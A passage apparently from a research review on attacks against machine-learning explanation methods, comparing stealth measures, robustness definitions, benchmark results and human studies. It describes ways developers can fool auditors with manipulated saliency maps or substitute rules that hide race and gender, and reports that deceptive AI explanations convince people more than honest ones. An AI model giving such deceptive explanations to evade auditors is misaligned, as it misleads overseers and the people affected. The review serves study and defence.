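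If an attack alters the input, the most useful measure of how well it preserves the prediction is the largest change in any class probability. If it alters the model, the most useful measure is how often the original and altered models give the same prediction.

### Whether anyone could notice

For attacks on images, the usual evidence of stealth is a limit on the size of the perturbation, but size has several definitions. The $L_0$ norm counts the altered values, the $L_2$ norm is the length of the whole change, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any value. Consider two changes to a 224 by 224 colour image whose values run from 0 to 1:

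| Change | Values altered ($L_0$) | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by 2/255 | 150,528 | 3.04 | 0.008 |
| One pixel changes from black to white | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

The white pixel is a smaller change than the change to every value under the first two norms, but a much larger one under the third. People might spot the pixel at once on a dark photograph, but they would probably miss the other change.

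Perceptual measures such as SSIM, or PESQ for sound, estimate what people notice, but asking people is more direct. *SCOOTER* (2025) describes a test in which participants rate 106 images, including 50 unmodified photographs and 50 altered by an attack, on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". The test is meant for attacks that change predictions, but it would also suit attacks on explanations. Participants see the altered image without the original beside it, as a doctor or an auditor would.

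A small perturbation to tabular data may still produce an impossible value. Mia and Pritom tested one attack that changed the length of a web address to a decimal, and another that pushed some features far outside their normal range. A simple check of data types and ranges would catch both, however close the altered row is to the original.

When the attacker supplies a whole dataset, each row may be genuine, so evaluators have to test for stealth with distribution tests, like those Laberge and colleagues gave their auditor. A sample that passes a test of the model's outputs could still fail a test of the inputs.

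Explanations can also reveal a manipulation by failing to fit the decisions they accompany. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, propose a check for an auditor who can see decisions and explanations but not the model:

1. Train several models to imitate the reported decisions.
2. Explain each imitation with a trusted explainer and average the results.
3. Measure how far the supplied explanations are from this average, and compare that with how far the imitations' own explanations are from it.

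If the supplied explanations are outliers, the auditor has reason to investigate. The method could in principle expose Slack and colleagues' models, since an imitation trained on their real decisions would learn to use gender. It would be less effective if other features reveal gender, because an imitation might use those features instead.

Schneider and colleagues also prove that a developer cannot safely claim that a feature has no influence if two inputs differ only in that feature and receive different decisions, because an auditor who finds such a pair can show that the claim is false. Real data may contain no such pair, and a model with a switch may detect one that the auditor creates artificially.

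The results of these tests depend on what the attacker and defender know. In Laberge and colleagues' study, the audited company knew the auditor's tests, and Dombrowski and colleagues let an attacker optimise against smoothing. Both tests are harder for the defender than Fang and Choromanska's test of denoising, in which the attacker had not prepared for the defence. For a fair evaluation, researchers should let the attacker optimise against the defence, and should tell the auditor how the attack works when they are testing its stealth.

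### Comparisons under one protocol

Most papers test one attack or defence with their own data and thresholds, so their results are hard to compare. Repetto and colleagues applied the same attack to ten explainers and eight networks, of which four were convolutional and four were transformers. They used three collections of medical images: skin lesions, children's chest X-rays and retinal scans. Over 100 steps, the attack lowers the scores of the pixels that originally scored highest. It changes no pixel value by more than 2/255 and keeps the predicted class. They attacked 100 images for each explainer and also tested lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise as ordinary disturbances.

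These are some of the results for the ResNet50 network on skin lesions. Grad-CAM++ is a refinement of Grad-CAM, and the distance is the $L_2$ norm of the difference between two maps:

| Explainer | Disturbance | Spatial agreement | SSIM | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Attack | 0.75 | 0.29 | 17.3 |
| DeepLIFT | Attack | 0.62 | 0.47 | 11.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Attack | 0.62 | 0.53 | 50.1 |
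| Grad-CAM++ | Lower contrast | 0.94 | 0.95 | 9.3 |
| Grad-CAM++ | JPEG compression | 0.83 | 0.78 | 25.9 |
| SmoothGrad | Attack | 0.78 | 0.62 | 9.5 |
| SmoothGrad | Lower contrast | 0.77 | 0.62 | 9.5 |
| SmoothGrad | JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.61 | 9.6 |

The gradient looks more robust than DeepLIFT by spatial agreement but less robust by the other two measures. Grad-CAM++ has a higher SSIM than DeepLIFT but also a much larger distance. The bright areas in Grad-CAM++ maps cover many pixels, so differences probably add up over more of the map.

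The attack clearly damaged Grad-CAM++ explanations more than ordinary disturbances did. For SmoothGrad, the values are almost identical for the attack and the ordinary disturbances. SmoothGrad adds random noise, so two runs on the same clean image may well differ by about this much. Without a comparison of two such runs, the figures don't show how much the attack contributed.

Repetto and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad was the most robust explainer for convolutional networks. Most of their results support this, but not all. On skin lesions with the ConvNeXt network, for example, Grad-CAM++ had a spatial agreement of 0.77 after the attack, compared with 0.60 for SmoothGrad.

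On transformers, AttnLRP, a version of LRP, resisted the attack better than LibraGrad, a gradient-based method. On the standard vision transformer, AttnLRP's maps of skin lesions kept an SSIM of 0.95 after the attack, compared with 0.87 after a loss of contrast and 0.76 after JPEG compression. The attack therefore changed the maps less than an ordinary change of lighting might. The network's accuracy was also lower after compression (80%) than after the loss of contrast (92%), so some of the maps may have changed because the predictions did.

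Mia and Pritom compared attacks instead of explainers. They ran six on data about phishing, malware, network intrusions and fraudulent online shops, using logistic regression, boosted trees and two neural networks. In place of gender or race, they chose features such as whether a website uses an encrypted connection. They first removed features that were strongly correlated with others, which should make some of the attacks harder. Their examples include:

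| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Exchanging outputs between cases | Encrypted connection fell from second place to last under SHAP; two other variants of the attack left it visible |
| Switching rules on artificial inputs | The protected feature fell from third place to outside the plotted ranks under LIME, and lost its usual first place under SHAP |
| Fine-tuning against LIME | The protected feature's average score fell from 0.35 to 0.14, and its rank from first to third |
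| Biased choice of reference rows | The protected feature's SHAP score fell by 200% |
| Genetic search for altered inputs, against SHAP | Spearman correlation between old and new rankings stayed above 0.92 |
| Optimised inputs against integrated gradients | 8% success on online shops, 0% on the other data |

They conclude that the four attacks designed to hide a feature are highly effective and the two that alter an input are not. But the two groups had different tasks, and hiding one feature is easier than reproducing a whole explanation. Also, a fall of 200% means the score changed from $s$ to $-s$, so the feature mattered as much as before but in the opposite direction. An auditor who ranked features by absolute score would still see it.

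Fine-tuning against LIME also changed some predictions, lowering the network's F1 score on the intrusion data from 82.1 to 76.9. The failures are uncertain because Mia and Pritom had no original code for the attack on integrated gradients and rebuilt it from the published description. They also tested it on only 50 cases per dataset, whereas its inventors had reported success rates of at least 97.5% on 1,000 cases of other malware data.

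### Different meanings of robustness

Even with common measurements, two papers can mean different things by a robust explanation. Noppel arranges the definitions in a hierarchy. Each one specifies which pairs of inputs it covers and what must hold for their explanations, after rescaling. Three of the most useful, from the strictest to the weakest, are:

| Pairs of inputs covered | Largest difference allowed between their explanations |
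|---|---|
| Nearby inputs | $K$ times the distance between the inputs |
| Nearby inputs | A fixed limit |
| Nearby inputs with the same predicted class | The same fixed limit |

A model and explainer that meet one definition also meet those below it, as long as the fixed limit is at least $K$ times the largest distance that counts as nearby. The reverse doesn't hold, because a fixed limit allows explanations to differ by the full limit however close the inputs are.

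The model that returns the larger of its two features fails the strictest of these definitions for every $K$, because its gradient flips between inputs that can be arbitrarily close. If the model uses a softplus unit with $\beta = 1$, it meets the definition with $K = 0.5$, because its gradient changes by at most half the distance between the inputs.

Some of the hierarchy's stricter definitions are useless in practice. If all inputs with the same predicted class had to receive identical explanations, every picture classified as a dog would have the same map. Requiring identical explanations only for nearby inputs is more reasonable, and researchers pursue this goal mainly through certificates.

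Noppel found that researchers use the term "attributional robustness" for different levels of the hierarchy, which matters when comparing an attack with a defence. An attack breaks all three definitions in the table if it keeps the predicted class, stays close to the original input and changes the explanation by more than the fixed limit. A defence that meets only the weakest definition gives no protection once the predicted class changes. Noppel also distinguishes a guarantee for one input from a guarantee for all inputs, since a distance that is safe around one image may not be safe around another.

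None of these definitions requires an explanation to be correct. If an attacker fine-tuned a network so that its explanation maps showed the same bright frame for every image, the network would meet even the strictest definition, because its maps never change.

### Whether people are misled

An attack can change a saliency map greatly without deceiving anyone. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano point out in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (2021) that people often see the input, prediction and explanation together and can check them against their own judgement. If a network correctly identifies a tumour but the map highlights healthy tissue, an expert may become suspicious while a beginner may trust the map. They argue that an attack should suit the user's expertise, the purpose of the explanation and the consequences of acting on it. By that standard,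 an attack that makes a map spell out words demonstrates control over the explainer but would not deceive users.

The strongest evidence on trust comes from Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*. They wrote a set of rules that used race and gender to decide whether a defendant was too risky to release on bail. They then searched for a second set that closely matched the first set's decisions but left out race and gender and mentioned features that experts expect, such as previous time in jail. This is possible when race and gender can be inferred from other features.

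Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw the misleading explanation than when they saw the classifier's actual rules. The comparison is well designed because it first establishes that people who know the actual rules distrust them. The experts' trust depended on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. An attack that removes a protected feature from a list of scores might work for the same reason, but the experts saw substitute rules, not the output of a manipulated LIME or SHAP.

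Schneider and colleagues tested explanations that were closer to attributions. They took Grad-CAM explanations of text classifications and edited the scores directly, either setting those of chosen words to zero or multiplying all scores by random factors. An experiment with 200 participants showed that deceptive explanations can fool people. Machine-learning detectors with enough knowledge of the subject matter recognised even seemingly minor deception with an accuracy above 80%. Direct editing gives a deceiver more freedom than most of the technical attacks, which have to use a genuine explainer.

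Written explanations from an AI system can also mislead. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), people rated the accuracy of statements using AI feedback that was sometimes deceptive. Deceptive systems that gave explanations convinced people more than honest ones did. The effect may not carry over to lists of feature scores, because the feedback in the experiment supported a particular conclusion, while readers of feature scores have to draw their own.

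*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) used real saliency maps but no deception. Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision judged gradient maps from three networks trained in different ways. Each student rated 60 image-map pairs on whether the map gave enough information and whether it made them trust the classification. Such ratings can't show that a map is accurate, since a successful attack would also produce maps that people trust.

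None of these four experiments included a direct test, which would show some participants a genuine attribution and others one that an attack had altered through the explainer. It would then compare their decisions, such as whether they approve a credit model or where they would take a biopsy.

They also don't show how often anyone has used such an attack to deceive a real auditor, regulator or customer. Mia and Pritom worked with realistic security data, but they ran the attacks themselves on models they had trained, as researchers did in the other experiments.
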